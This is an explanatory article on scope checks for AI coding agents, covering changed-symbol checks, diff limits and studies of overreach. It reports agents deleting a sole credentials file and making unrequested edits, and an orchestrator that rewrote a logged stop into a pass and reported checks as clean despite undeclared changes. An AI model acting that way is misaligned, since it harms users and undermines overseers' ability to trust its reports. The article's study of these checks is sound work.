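# What static analysis and Git diffs miss when checking whether AI-written code stayed in scope

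## Why AI-written code needs a scope check

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a repository (the folder that holds a program's source code and its history) to complete a task. Examples include Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts and verifies the result, repeating these steps until the task is complete. To fix failing tests, for example, the agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for and reads the relevant source files, edits them and runs the tests again. It can run any command the user could run from the terminal, and the user doesn't have to name the files or the commands.

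So the person who asked often doesn't know beforehand which files will change. Claude Code has a manual mode that requires approval for each file edit and shell command. But in recent versions, interactive sessions start in a mode where a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code therefore writes many edits to disk before anyone has looked at them.

A scope check compares what the agent changed with what the task permitted it to change. The easiest kind to automate works on source text. A tool lists the functions and classes that the agent edited and reports any that are not on the permitted list. But some of a program's behaviour is determined only when the program starts or runs, and a list of edited functions can miss that behaviour.

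### What a task authorizes

When someone asks an AI agent to fix one bug, they permit it to change some code but, by implication, not the rest. The authorized set is the files or symbols the agent may change for that task. A symbol is a named program element, such as a function, class, method or module-level variable.

For example, a Python web service that bills customers might have a function `billing.totals.round_total`, which rounds an invoice amount to whole cents, and a function `billing.refunds.issue_refund`, which sends money back to a customer. The dotted names show where the functions are, so `round_total` is in the file `totals.py` in the folder `billing`. A customer complains that an amount of 10.125 was rounded to 10.12 instead of 10.13. The maintainer tells the agent to make `round_total` round half-cents up and to change nothing else. The authorized set therefore contains only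 `round_total`. `issue_refund` is out of scope, and an unexpected change in its behavior would do the most harm because it pays money out.

The agent's edit looks like this as a Git diff, the line-by-line difference between two recorded states of a repository (Git is the program that records them):

```diff
 def round_total(amount):
-    return round(amount, 2)
+    return amount.quantize(CENT, rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
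```

The agent removed the line marked with a minus sign and added the line marked with a plus sign. Python's built-in `round` rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, which produced the 10.12. The file already defined `CENT` and imported `ROUND_HALF_UP`, so the agent had no reason to change anything else.

Few real tasks come with such an exact list. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites Madatha's count across 10,008 repositories, in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries. The figure is second-hand and only indicative, but it fits how people use these tools. The agent infers the boundary from the request, and a reviewer infers it again later, perhaps differently. With a written list, someone can count where the agent's changes match it and where they don't. The pilot study *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*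 (2026) records for each task how many expected targets the agent reached, how many expected edits it omitted, how many extra edits it made and how many protected artifacts it modified.

### Why passing tests are not enough

Tsai (2026), in *Decision Analysis*, describes a change that raises an application's session timeout, the time after which it logs a user out, from 30 minutes to 24 hours. Every authentication test passes because none checks how long a session lasts. The example is invented but plausible. Someone who walks away from a shared computer at noon could still be logged in the next morning.

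Code review can miss it too. A reviewer who opens a pull request (a proposed change) about authentication will concentrate on the authentication logic, and the diff doesn't mark the timeout line as outside the task. According to Tsai, monitoring doesn't help much either, because a dashboard of error rates and latency doesn't connect a shift in the numbers to a particular edit.

Adding a test of session length would catch this change, but somebody would have to think of session length while planning work on logins, and then do the same for every other setting the agent can reach. The test also wouldn't establish whether the agent had permission to make the change. If the team had already been planning to move to 24-hour sessions, the change would be harmless, even welcome, but the login task would still not have authorized it. Conversely, an agent that makes `round_total` round every amount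 down has written a bad fix but stayed in scope.

In practice, many changes like the timeout can pass a test suite. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real GitHub issues, on which an agent's patch counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, generated extra tests to find passing patches that behave differently from the developer's own fix. On average, running all of the developers' tests failed to identify 82.7% of those patches. This is not an error rate, because a patch can differ from the developer's fix and still be correct. Tests written by the agent don't obviously solve the problem. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, agents test what a function should do but rarely test what should stay unchanged, which is the kind of test the timeout case needed. *Engineering Reliable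 Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness. That seems right, but confirming that a patch is correct doesn't establish that the agent was permitted to make every change in it.

Maintainers object to stray edits when they see them. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after adjusting for their general strictness. They accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged years before. One rejection category covers patches that touch unrelated code and break it. Others, such as style or a fix that doesn't work, have little to do with scope. The newest model in the study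 dates from late 2025.

### How often agents exceed their scope

The most direct measurements are of what *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls overeager actions. An action is overeager if the prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads something sensitive. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files: two trash files, two project files, and `.env.old`, the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The run still counted as a success at the stated task because the trash was gone.

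The benchmark has 500 such scenarios, and Qu and colleagues made about 7,500 runs with four agent products and six models. The share of runs with at least one overeager action ranged from 0.2% for OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7 to 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The product mattered more than the model. When Sonnet 4.6 ran in OpenHands, the share was 1.1%. In this study, OpenHands stopped to ask before continuing.

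They also tested whether spelling out the scope helps, using a separate set of 76 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a block of text stating what the user had authorized. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overreached with the block in place, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. For two other models, removing the block raised the rate by 17.2 and 11.9 percentage points. These effects are large, but there are reasons to treat them with caution. When one of the no-block tests was repeated with a different random seed, the rate fell from 21.1% to 6.6%. On the 500-scenario set, where the wording, the clutter in the folder and other features varied at the same time, the gap for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 points and was not statistically significant. Writing the scope down probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

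Fixed rules decided what counted as overeager. For example, one rule fires if `.env.old` disappears. To check the rules, two people labelled 50 of the runs by hand. The rules had flagged 25 of these, and the human labels confirmed 19. The other six were false positives, runs that were flagged but weren't overeager. The sample contained no false negatives, which are real cases that the rules miss. Recall, the share of real cases that the rules find, was therefore 19 out of 19, or 1.00. However, the annotators could see the rules' verdicts while labelling, so the perfect score is somewhat suspect.

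A second study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from much the same group and used more aggressive methods to find overreach. Across 10,000 runs on benign tasks, 19.51% were overeager, with rates from 4.80% to 57.20% depending on the pairing of agent and model. The software steered runs toward the kinds of scenario that had already triggered overreach, and it added text or files that nudged the agent further. Qu and colleagues call the 19.51% figure an elicitation rate, not a measure of prevalence, so it doesn't show how often agents overreach on tasks at an ordinary company.

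The two studies got very different results for OpenHands. With Sonnet 4.6, it overreached in 1.1% of runs in the first study and 42.8% in the second, going from the most restrained product to the least. Part of the reason may be that SNARE also counts any run that adds or deletes a file unasked, including files the user would have been happy with. Such an inconsistent ranking isn't much use to anyone choosing between the products. In both studies, though, all four products sometimes overreached on requests with no attacker involved.

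Both studies mostly measure actions such as deletions, credential reads and writes to configuration files. They don't measure hidden semantic changes, where an edit alters what the program does in a way the changed lines don't reveal. A few rules in the first benchmark do concern code, including `gutted_require_auth`. But the file rule in SNARE compares the lists of files before and after a run, so an agent could rewrite the body of `issue_refund` inside the existing `refunds.py` without triggering it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) works at a similar level, counting unrequested file creations, reads, updates and deletions.

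*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) comes closest to a measurement on code itself. The researchers took 6,728 successful runs by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench, and split each patch into contiguous blocks of changed lines. They then reverted the blocks one at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that they probed further changed the program's behaviour. Human developers did no better by this measure, since on average 88.7% of the agents' blocks were needed to pass the tests, against 86.4% of the developers'.

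Unneeded code isn't necessarily unauthorized. Another count in the same study is closer to a measure of scope. Of the 14,591 code blocks that the agents wrote, 2,607 (about 18%) were outside every function that the developer's patch had touched. This isn't a violation rate, because a bug can have more than one legitimate fix and the developer's patch didn't define which functions the agents could change. Goel and colleagues also had the models review their own patches and drop every block they couldn't justify. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code this way, which is low recall if the agent is supposed to check its own scope.

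### Reading an edit without running it

To measure scope in code, a tool needs to know which symbols changed, but a diff shows only which lines changed. The tool can match lines to symbols using a syntax tree, the structured form of source code that a parser produces. For `round_total`, the tree contains a function definition with a name, one parameter and a return statement, along with the line numbers where the definition begins and ends. If the changed line is in that range, the tool can report that the agent edited `round_total`.

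This is a small piece of static analysis, which means drawing conclusions about a program from its code without running it. For example, a static tool can read `refunds.py` and report how many arguments `issue_refund` takes. Some facts exist only at runtime, when the program is running. The amount 10.125 arrives with a customer's order, and the source code contains only the name `amount`.

A call graph is a map of which functions can call which others. If `create_invoice` calls `round_total`, the map has an arrow from the first to the second. A static tool can draw that arrow as long as the call names its target in the source. If `create_invoice` instead read the name of its rounding function from a settings file at runtime, the tool might draw no arrow, or draw arrows to every function that could fit.

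A scope check on code can produce false positives and false negatives, as could the rules about deleted files. If the agent adds a line near the top of `refunds.py`, a crude tool may report `issue_refund` as edited because its line numbers moved. This false positive wastes a minute of the maintainer's time. If the agent has changed what `issue_refund` does and the tool lists only `round_total`, the result is a false negative. This can do much more harm, because a clean result gives the maintainer no reason to open the refund code.

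## How a changed-symbol check works

A changed-symbol check uses the source code and the Git diff to identify the set of changed symbols, C, and compares it with the set of authorized symbols, A. It reports no out-of-scope changes if every symbol in C is also in A (C ⊆ A). This comparison is trivial, and most of the work and room for error is in computing C.

Suppose the agent fixes `round_total` as the maintainer asked, but also changes how invoices print the currency. Before the task, `billing/totals.py` looked like this, with line numbers added:

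```
 1  from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP
 2
 3  CENT = Decimal("0.01")
 4
 5
 6  def round_total(amount):
 7      return round(amount, 2)
 8
 9
10  def format_total(amount, currency):
11      total = round_total(amount)
12      return f"{total} {currency}"
```

With the surrounding unchanged lines switched off, the agent's edit gives a ten-line diff:

```diff
diff --git a/billing/totals.py b/billing/totals.py
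index 3f1c2ab..9d04e7c 100644
--- a/billing/totals.py
+++ b/billing/totals.py
@@ -7 +7 @@ def round_total(amount):
-    return round(amount, 2)
+    return amount.quantize(CENT, rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
@@ -12 +12 @@ def format_total(amount, currency):
-    return f"{total} {currency}"
+    return f"{currency} {total}"
```

The first four lines identify the file. Each line that starts with `@@` gives the position of a change in the old and new versions. The check then works as follows.

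1. Fix the base commit, the recorded state that everything else is relative to. The tool should store its identifier before the agent starts. If it compares with the latest commit at the end instead, an agent that commits its own work leaves an empty diff.
2. Take the diff between the base commit and the files as the agent left them. A plain `git diff` leaves out new files that nobody has added to Git yet, so the tool has to list those separately (files that the project tells Git to ignore are a further problem).
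3. Parse both versions of every changed file. The old version matters because a deleted function exists only there.
4. Map each changed line to the definition that encloses it, using the old tree for removed lines and the new tree for added ones. `round_total` covers lines 6 and 7, and `format_total` covers lines 10 to 12, so line 7 belongs to the first and line 12 to the second.
5. Compare the old and new syntax trees of each of those definitions. In `round_total`, the return statement contained a call to `round` and now contains a call to `quantize`. In `format_total`, two parts of a string have swapped places. Both trees differ, so both functions count as changed.
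6. Collect the changed symbols. Here C = {`billing.totals.round_total`, `billing.totals.format_total`}.
7. Test C ⊆ A. The authorized set contains only `round_total`, so the test fails and the tool reports `format_total`.

The customer's invoice would read "EUR 10.13" instead of "10.13 EUR". The maintainer may prefer the new format but didn't ask for it. If the agent reverts the second change, C and A are the same and the report is clean.

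The function names that a diff shows after each pair of `@@` signs can't reliably replace parsing, because they may not match the symbol that changed. By default, Git prints the nearest earlier line that begins with a letter, an underscore or a dollar sign. If the agent added a constant at the bottom of the file, Git would label that change `format_total`, the function above it.

The tool also shouldn't rely on the agent's own list of changed files. In the AI code editor Cursor, that list has covered only edits made with the agent's built-in editing tools, according to a reply in the forum thread *Code changed generated by python script is not included in summary file list*. Files the agent changed by running a script didn't appear.

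Existing tools do parts of this job, though often for other purposes. semctx reports the symbols that a diff affects. sheridan-diffract compares a Python package's public names at two commits to check whether the developer labelled the change correctly. That wouldn't be enough for a scope check, because the fix to `round_total` neither adds nor removes a name. The review tool Baz does more than a scope check needs. Its documentation page, *Diff*, describes a graph of the syntax nodes in both versions and the possible transformations between them, while a scope check only has to detect whether two trees differ.

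### Which symbol does a line belong to?

Two tools can follow these steps and still compute different sets of changed symbols from the same diff, even for plain code, because the steps don't define what counts as a symbol.

Some lines are outside every function and class, and Python runs these module-level statements when it loads the file. If the file had not yet imported `ROUND_HALF_UP`, the agent would have had to edit line 1, which no definition encloses. A strict tool would report that import as out of scope even though the authorized fix needs it, while a lenient one would allow every import, including unnecessary ones. Dropping lines that have no enclosing definition is the worst option, because those edits would never appear in C. One workable option is to treat the top level of the file as its own symbol, which the maintainer can choose whether to authorize.

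If the agent changed `CENT` from 0.01 to 0.1, the new `round_total` would round to tenths, even though the function's own code hadn't changed. A tool that collects only functions and classes would miss the edit. The code tool reflex extracts Python symbols in *python.rs*, which collects functions, classes, methods and variables, and treats uppercase module-level names as constants. A check using this kind of extractor would add `CENT` to C and report it. The check could also add the functions that read `CENT`, but it would first have to find them all.

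If the agent renames `round_total` to `round_invoice_total`, a comparison by name finds one deleted symbol and one new one. The new name isn't in the authorized set, so the tool reports it even if the body is what the maintainer wanted. Every function that calls `round_total` also has to change, so it ends up in C too. The tool could instead match functions by the similarity of their bodies, as Git does with files to guess which were renamed, but then somebody has to choose a similarity threshold.

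When a function moves within a file, the diff shows removed lines in one place and added lines in another. A comparison by name finds the same syntax tree under the same name, so it can ignore the move. A move to another file is harder to check. If the agent moves `format_total` to a new file, `billing/display.py`, the function's text can stay identical, but its full name changes, and so does the place where Python looks up the names it uses. Its call to `round_total` then refers to whatever `display.py` defines or imports under that name.

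Comparing trees helps most with formatting changes. A formatter that rewraps long lines can touch half the functions in a file without changing any of their trees. Git's option to ignore whitespace isn't a safe substitute in Python, because indentation is part of the syntax. Moving a line four spaces to the left can take it out of an `if` block, and a diff that ignores whitespace won't show the move. Python's standard parser also discards comments, so a comparison based on it misses edits to them. Those edits don't affect how the program runs, but "change nothing else" arguably covers comments too.

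A line in a method has two enclosing definitions, the method and its class. Attributing an edit to the method is the natural choice, but authorizing a class should then also authorize its methods. Tools also differ on whether the decorator line above a function belongs to it. If a file doesn't parse, the tool has no syntax tree to compare, so reporting "unknown" is better than giving a clean report. Developers should document these choices, because a clean report means less if the tool ignores constants.

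### The case for the check

The check finds edits that tests and reviewers tend to miss. The billing tests may well pass with the currency and the amount swapped, and a reviewer reading a diff about rounding could overlook the last line. The check reports the changed function. In the study by Goel and colleagues, a changed-symbol check that authorized only the functions in the developer's patch would have flagged most of the code blocks that the agents wrote elsewhere.

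It also doesn't rely on the agent's judgment of its own work, which matters because the models in that study missed most of their own unneeded code. Parsing a few files takes well under a second, so the check can run after every edit, while the agent can still undo a mistake. Two runs on the same commits with the same list give the same result, whereas a language model may give different results on the same diff. The documentation of NoWreck, another tool that verifies diffs by fixed rules, cautions that "deterministic" describes how the tool decides and is not "a promise of perfect analysis".

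Some evidence suggests that automatic checks of this general kind change what agents do. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns the written instructions that projects keep for coding agents into executable checks. Some search the syntax tree for forbidden patterns, some intercept shell commands, and others examine which modules import which. The syntax-tree and module checks can run on a whole repository or only on a diff. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, agents that received feedback from the checks complied with 88.3% of the constraints, compared with 67.0% when the instructions were only in the prompt and 50.3% when a model reflected on its own compliance. The constraints covered style, tools and architecture, not which symbols a task permits the agent to edit, so the result only indirectly supports a scope check.

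### Tsai's scope audit

Tsai compares C with A more formally, using three sets to describe each piece of agent work. The visible scope is the part of the specification a person has selected to govern the task. The artifact scope, which corresponds to A, contains the files, functions or other items the agent is supposed to modify. The outcome scope, which corresponds to C, contains the items whose content it did modify. A map of declared relations links requirements to code, so the audit can also trace an edit back to a requirement that might explain it. Tsai defines five states from these sets.

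| State | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Normal | All edits are in the artifact scope, and the map connects that scope to the visible scope |
| Over Outcome | An edit is outside the artifact scope, and the map traces it to one source |
| Indeterminate | An edit is outside the artifact scope, and the map traces it to several possible sources |
| Decision Vacancy | An edit is outside the artifact scope, and the map traces it to nothing |
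| Unobservable | The audit detects no modification |

Suppose an agent is asked to add OAuth, a standard for delegated login, in the folder `src/auth/`. In the first session it edits two authorized functions, so the state is Normal. In the second it also lengthens the session timeout in `src/session/config.py`, so the state is Over Outcome. In the third it adds a cache that no requirement mentions, which is a Decision Vacancy. Tsai also combines the edits from all sessions and compares them with what the original specification reaches, because an agent can stay within the scope of each session while the scopes themselves drift.

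According to Tsai, comparing actual with intended scope is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always finish with a yes or a no, and it needs no semantic understanding of the code. That is correct once both sets exist, because they are finite and a program can check the items one at a time. But somebody has to draw up the artifact scope and the map of relations, and that can take a lot of understanding. In the OAuth scenario, the session settings file is within reach of the specification in the second session, because OAuth tokens need session management, yet the cumulative analysis counts the same file as out of reach. Since Tsai's own example classifies one file both ways, two teams drawing up their own maps are likely to disagree as well.

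Some limits on a task are also hard to express as a set of items. Sharma discusses a Visual Studio Code rule that forbids one component from using another's storage keys just to change the other component. File paths and import graphs aren't enough to check this, because the answer depends on the code's purpose. ContextCov gives such rules to a language model, whose verdict produces a warning rather than a block.

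The five states also don't cover every case, although Tsai describes them as exhaustive. If all edits are in the artifact scope but the map doesn't connect that scope to the specification, none of the five definitions applies. Tsai handles this case separately, with an audit that can flag such a scope before the agent writes any code.

A Normal result guarantees that no item on the map outside the artifact scope has changed its content, and that the artifact scope has some link to the specification. It doesn't show what the edited items do when the program runs. Tsai excludes faults that only appear at runtime, and notes that the audit can't see changes to items missing from the map. Tsai would still let Normal changes get fast-track review, perhaps with automatic approval, so review would depend heavily on the label.

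For teams without such a map, Tsai suggests a lighter version that needs only Git and compares the files named in the request with the files in the diff. In the invoice example, it would flag nothing because `format_total` is in the same file as `round_total`.

### Claim Plane, a check before each write

A changed-symbol check runs after the edit. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, July 2026) describes a system that allows or blocks each write before it happens. The paper focuses on several agents working on one repository at the same time, but the same mechanism can confine a single agent.

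Before it starts, each agent declares an intent, which names the exact base commit and the whole files, symbols or bounded regions (ranges of lines) the agent plans to change. The agent gets permission for a committed write at once, if the write doesn't conflict with another agent's intent. A contingent write is one the agent may turn out to need, so the system doesn't decide on it until the agent attempts it. The system then narrows the request to the file or lines concerned, checks it against the other active intents, and grants or refuses it. It refuses any write the agent never declared, so if the intent covers only lines 6 and 7 of `totals.py`, the change to the currency format never reaches the file.

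In the strict version, the agent must send each write request to a trusted program, the broker, which checks it against the current intent before writing to the files. The broker also records the state of the whole repository before and after each write. If a tracked file changes by any other route, the record no longer matches and the next request fails. Since line numbers shift as the agent works, the system translates each write back to the line numbers of the base commit before checking it.

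Nikolaev's safety proposition is that the system accepts no governed write outside the committed scope of the current intent. It has four assumptions:

- All governed changes to the repository pass through the broker.
- The registry of intents makes each update completely or not at all.
- An operating-system lock and a numbered token keep out any writer that a newer one has replaced.
- A verifier checks the final state of the files as the broker recorded it.

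Nikolaev calls the proposition informal and supports it with a proof sketch. The first assumption is the hardest to meet in practice. An agent with an ordinary shell can change a file by running a script, so the broker needs a sandbox that blocks every other way to write. The prototype's strict version relies on Linux sandbox features. Nikolaev says that where the agent can write directly, the system falls back on comparing diffs and the guarantee is weaker.

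Even if all four assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only where the agent writes. An agent allowed to write lines 6 and 7 can put any code there, whatever that code does at runtime. Nikolaev says the system doesn't replace tests, code review or checks on behaviour. According to the paper's limitations section, symbol extraction is "Python-first", and other languages need adapters. The paper doesn't describe how the prototype handles constants, renames or moved functions.

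Nikolaev tested Claim Plane on six pairs of tasks from CooperBench, a benchmark that gives two agents different features to build in the same repository. Nikolaev calls the trial preliminary. A pair passed if both features worked and the combined code passed its tests. Without any control, two pairs passed. When Claim Plane treated all planned changes as committed, all six passed, but it made the agents take turns on every pair. When it distinguished between committed and contingent writes, three passed; in that version, it granted seven contingent writes and stopped two runs for undeclared writes. In a fourth arm, the agents just took turns on every pair, and four pairs passed.

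A month later, Nikolaev's second *Claim Plane* paper (2026) reported 360 runs on 30 pairs. The fully committed version and simple turn-taking now each passed 45 of 90 runs, which suggests that the gap between them in the first trial was chance. Uncontrolled agents passed 21. The version with contingent writes passed only 20, largely because the system stopped 46 of its 90 runs for attempting an undeclared write. In 45 of the 46, the agent had declared the file but tried to write outside the declared regions. Fifteen of those attempts were within ten lines of a declared region.

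It's not clear how many of the 46 writes a maintainer would have objected to. One model wrote the declarations before another did the coding, so a stop shows that the coder departed from the planner's guess, not that it exceeded a person's permission. The planner almost always named the right file but often got the lines wrong, which suggests that very detailed authorized sets are prone to error. A list of functions is coarser than a list of line ranges and may be easier to get right, but neither trial tested that.

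### A file-level check in use

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, by Abdo and Brom (November 2026), reports on several weeks of real work with a simpler check. In their workflow for Claude Code, a main agent, the orchestrator, gives a second agent, the executor, each task and a list of the files it may change. Before each round of work, the orchestrator records the path, size and modification time of every file in the project's main folder. After each block of tasks, it takes a new inventory and tests whether every file that has appeared, changed or vanished is on the list of some task run so far in that round. This is C ⊆ A again, with files in place of symbols. If the test fails, the round is supposed to stop.

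Across nine features in seven projects, the orchestrator flagged 11 of 247 checks. Few of these involved an agent overreaching. Six came from a cloud-sync program writing to the same folder. In three, the orchestrator had changed files outside any task, mostly because the authors had asked it to. One came from a verification command that rebuilt some files, and one from cache files left by a syntax check that the executor ran on its own initiative.

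Only four of the 11 flagged checks stopped the work, three because of the sync program and one because of the cache files. In three others, the orchestrator recorded a reason and carried on. In two more, the round stopped because a task had failed its own verification. In another, the orchestrator deleted the sync program's files without asking, and the round then paused for the authors. In the remaining one, it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop stayed in the log, but the next block went ahead anyway. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks the orchestrator had marked as clean, including files it had deleted without asking. The 11 flagged checks therefore include only what the orchestrator reported, and can't be used to estimate how often agents left their scope.

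The workflow's instructions state that the check doesn't detect writes outside the folder. Abdo and Brom add two more limits. First, each inventory covers the whole round, so the check may miss a later task's change to a file that an earlier task had declared. In one project, Abdo and Brom edited a book chapter online while a task was working on it, and the check passed. Second, the orchestrator both runs the check and records the result.

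The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that the check prevented anything. The people who ran the study also designed the workflow and were its only users, and five of the nine features produced books, a research dossier or a research paper instead of software. Their main suggestion is to have ordinary software do the check instead of the model. The software would compare fingerprints of the file contents and impose a stop that the model could neither continue past nor rewrite. They haven't tested this.

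## Changed text, changed behaviour and permission

Even if ordinary software ran the scope check and no model could overrule it, the check would still compare only the places where text changed. The maintainer of the billing service cares more about what the program does afterwards. Three things are easy to confuse here:

- C, the symbols whose text changed, which the check already computes.
- B, the symbols whose behaviour changed. A symbol is in B if there is at least one run in which it returns a different value, or has a different effect, than in the old version of the program. Both versions start from the same state and receive the same inputs.
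- The permitted effects, which are the differences in behaviour that the task allows. For the rounding task, they include an invoice that reads 10.13 instead of 10.12.

### Text without behaviour, behaviour without text

Suppose the agent renames the variable `total` in `format_total` to `rounded`. This changes the function's syntax tree, so `format_total` is in C. But the function still returns the same text for every amount, so it isn't in B. This is a refactoring, a change to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour.

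Agents often refactor code, and much of this work is cosmetic. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 26.1% of agents' commits in open-source Java projects were explicitly aimed at refactoring. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), an agent given only a general request to improve maintainability mostly made small, safe edits, and 41–57% of its refactoring operations were variable renames.

Behaviour can also change where the text doesn't. Suppose `issue_refund` looks like this:

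```python
def issue_refund(payment, amount):
    refund = round_total(amount)
    if refund == payment.total:
        payment.mark_refunded()
    gateway.send(payment.customer, refund)
```

The agent fixes the rounding but also decides that `round_total` should return text, since the result ends up on an invoice:

```diff
 def round_total(amount):
-    return round(amount, 2)
+    return str(amount.quantize(CENT, rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP))
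```

Invoices still look right because `format_total` puts the amount into a line of text. But `payment.total` is a `Decimal`, and in Python a string never equals a `Decimal`, even if both display as 10.13. The comparison in `issue_refund` is now always false, and Python raises no error. If the payment gateway accepts amounts as text, the customer gets the money, but the payment is never marked as refunded, so someone can refund it again. The report shows no problems because C contains only `round_total`, which the agent had permission to edit, although B contains `issue_refund`.

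*Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program* (Horwitz, 1990) uses a tiny program to show how changes in text differ from changes in behaviour. The program sets `x` to 0, changes it to 1 if a condition holds, copies `x` to `y` and prints `y`. If a programmer changes the 1 to a 2, a text comparison flags one line, but the lines that copy and print the value also behave differently. If the programmer instead renames `x` to `a`, three lines differ but the program prints the same output.

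A function can be in B even if neither its own code nor anything it calls has changed. *Interprocedural Semantic Change-Impact Analysis using Equivalence Relations* (Gyori, Lahiri and Partush, 2016) gives the example of a C function that prints a version number followed by a character its caller passes in. An edit elsewhere makes the caller pass a null character instead of a newline, which changes the program's output. The function still does the same thing given the same arguments, so a tool that compares functions one at a time finds no difference in it.

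### When a refactoring isn't one

A tool that skips every edit described as a refactoring can miss changes in behaviour. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method, `getTokenList`, that copied an array into a new list and returned the list. A refactoring replaced the copying with a single call to `Arrays.asList`, which returns a fixed-size view of the original array. Code elsewhere that adds an item to the list now crashes, and code that replaces an item also changes the array.

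People find such cases hard to judge. Three of the researchers independently labelled 183 commits that contained refactorings, then had to debate 41 of them before deciding whether behaviour had changed. Their tool generates tests and runs them on both versions of the code. Every behaviour change it reported was real, but it missed more than 40% of the commits that changed behaviour. Roughly half of the 183 commits changed behaviour, but the researchers deliberately included commits that mixed refactoring with other changes, so this doesn't show how often refactorings go wrong in general.

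Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to return the original if they couldn't do so safely. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the rewrites gave a different output from the original on at least one input. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 passed the existing tests. The models are old (GPT-4o did best), so the rates may not hold today.

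Testing can prove that two versions aren't equivalent by finding one input for which their outputs differ, but even thousands of matching outputs prove only that the versions agree on the inputs tested. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses this limit.

### The argument from a clean report

A clean report establishes that C ⊆ A. To conclude that the change stayed in scope, the maintainer also needs four premises:

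1. The diff contains every relevant change.
2. The tool assigns each changed line to the symbols that the line governs.
3. Untouched symbols behave as before, or are linked to the change by connections the tool can see.
4. Permission to edit a symbol covers whatever the edit makes the program do.

The first two premises make C complete, so the agent had permission for every edit it made. The third rules out behaviour changes that the tool can't detect. The fourth extends the permission from the edits to their effects. The conclusion follows if all four hold, but if any fails, a change can be out of scope even when the report is clean and correct about the text.

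Gyori and colleagues give a formal counterpart of the first two premises. They call a diff sound if the two versions run identically on any run that executes only statements the diff matches as unchanged. A simple way to get a sound diff is to treat every statement in an edited procedure as changed, which is close to what a changed-symbol check does. This works in the simplified language they use for their proofs, where a program consists entirely of procedures, but in Python a lot of code can run outside them.

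Premise 1 can fail when code is generated, because the code that runs may not be in the diff. Premise 2 can fail when a function has decorators, because a line outside the function can change its behaviour. Premise 3 can fail when a program uses dynamic imports or reflection, because they connect symbols through names that may exist only at runtime. Premise 4 can fail even in a program that uses none of these features.

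### Does permission to edit cover the effects?

The string version of `round_total` satisfies the first three premises. The diff shows the edit, the changed line is inside `round_total`, and `issue_refund` calls that function by name, so a call graph would connect the two functions. But the maintainer asked for different rounding and never agreed to a system that can refund the same payment twice.

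Some evaluations of agents nevertheless rely on something like premise 4. In one worked example from the rubric in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), every edit counts as authorized because it is inside the scope named in the plan. Editing a file outside the plan, committing or pushing would have changed the verdict. Likewise, Qu and colleagues never count an authorized action as overeager, whatever it writes. How much this matters depends on how specifically someone describes the authorized actions. The string version qualifies if the action is "edit `round_total`", but not if it is "make `round_total` round half-cents up and keep everything else the same".

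Practical considerations support the premise. Someone who delegates a function to a colleague usually trusts them with its consequences, and a list of symbols is much easier to write than a list of effects. If permission covered no effects outside the edited function, the agent couldn't make the change the maintainer asked for. Even the correct fix changes the behaviour of `issue_refund`, since a refund of 10.125 used to pay out 10.12 and now pays out 10.13. The maintainer may be happy with the extra cent or may not have thought about it, and the instruction to change nothing else doesn't settle which is true.

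*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) describes a more serious, invented case. A company is replacing broad credentials, which open a whole workspace, with narrow ones that cover a single task. A coding agent adds a connector to another service and reuses a convenient helper that fetches a broad credential. The connector works, and the tests pass because their simulated service authorizes every tool. Even if the agent had permission to write to every file it changed, the deployed software can now do more than the company's policy allows.

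An edit can also exceed the request without affecting behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to fill in a function's missing logic. It did so correctly, but also rewrote the function's existing documentation. A check that allows edits anywhere in the function can't distinguish the requested logic from the unrequested documentation changes.

Data from Goel and colleagues suggest that much unneeded code is inside functions that an agent has reason to edit. In one analysis, 57% of the 3,753 code blocks that their test flagged as unneeded were inside functions that the developer's patch had also changed. A changed-symbol check that authorized those functions would have reported none of these blocks. Goel and colleagues also compared the behaviour of 3,559 flagged blocks with that of the developer's fix. They found that 44.6% of the blocks changed behaviour in a way that the developer's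 fix didn't. Another 35.5% behaved like the developer's fix, so that code was probably useful and the tests had failed to exercise it. Goel and colleagues don't report how many of the unrequested changes were inside the developer's functions, so these figures can't show how often premise 4 fails.

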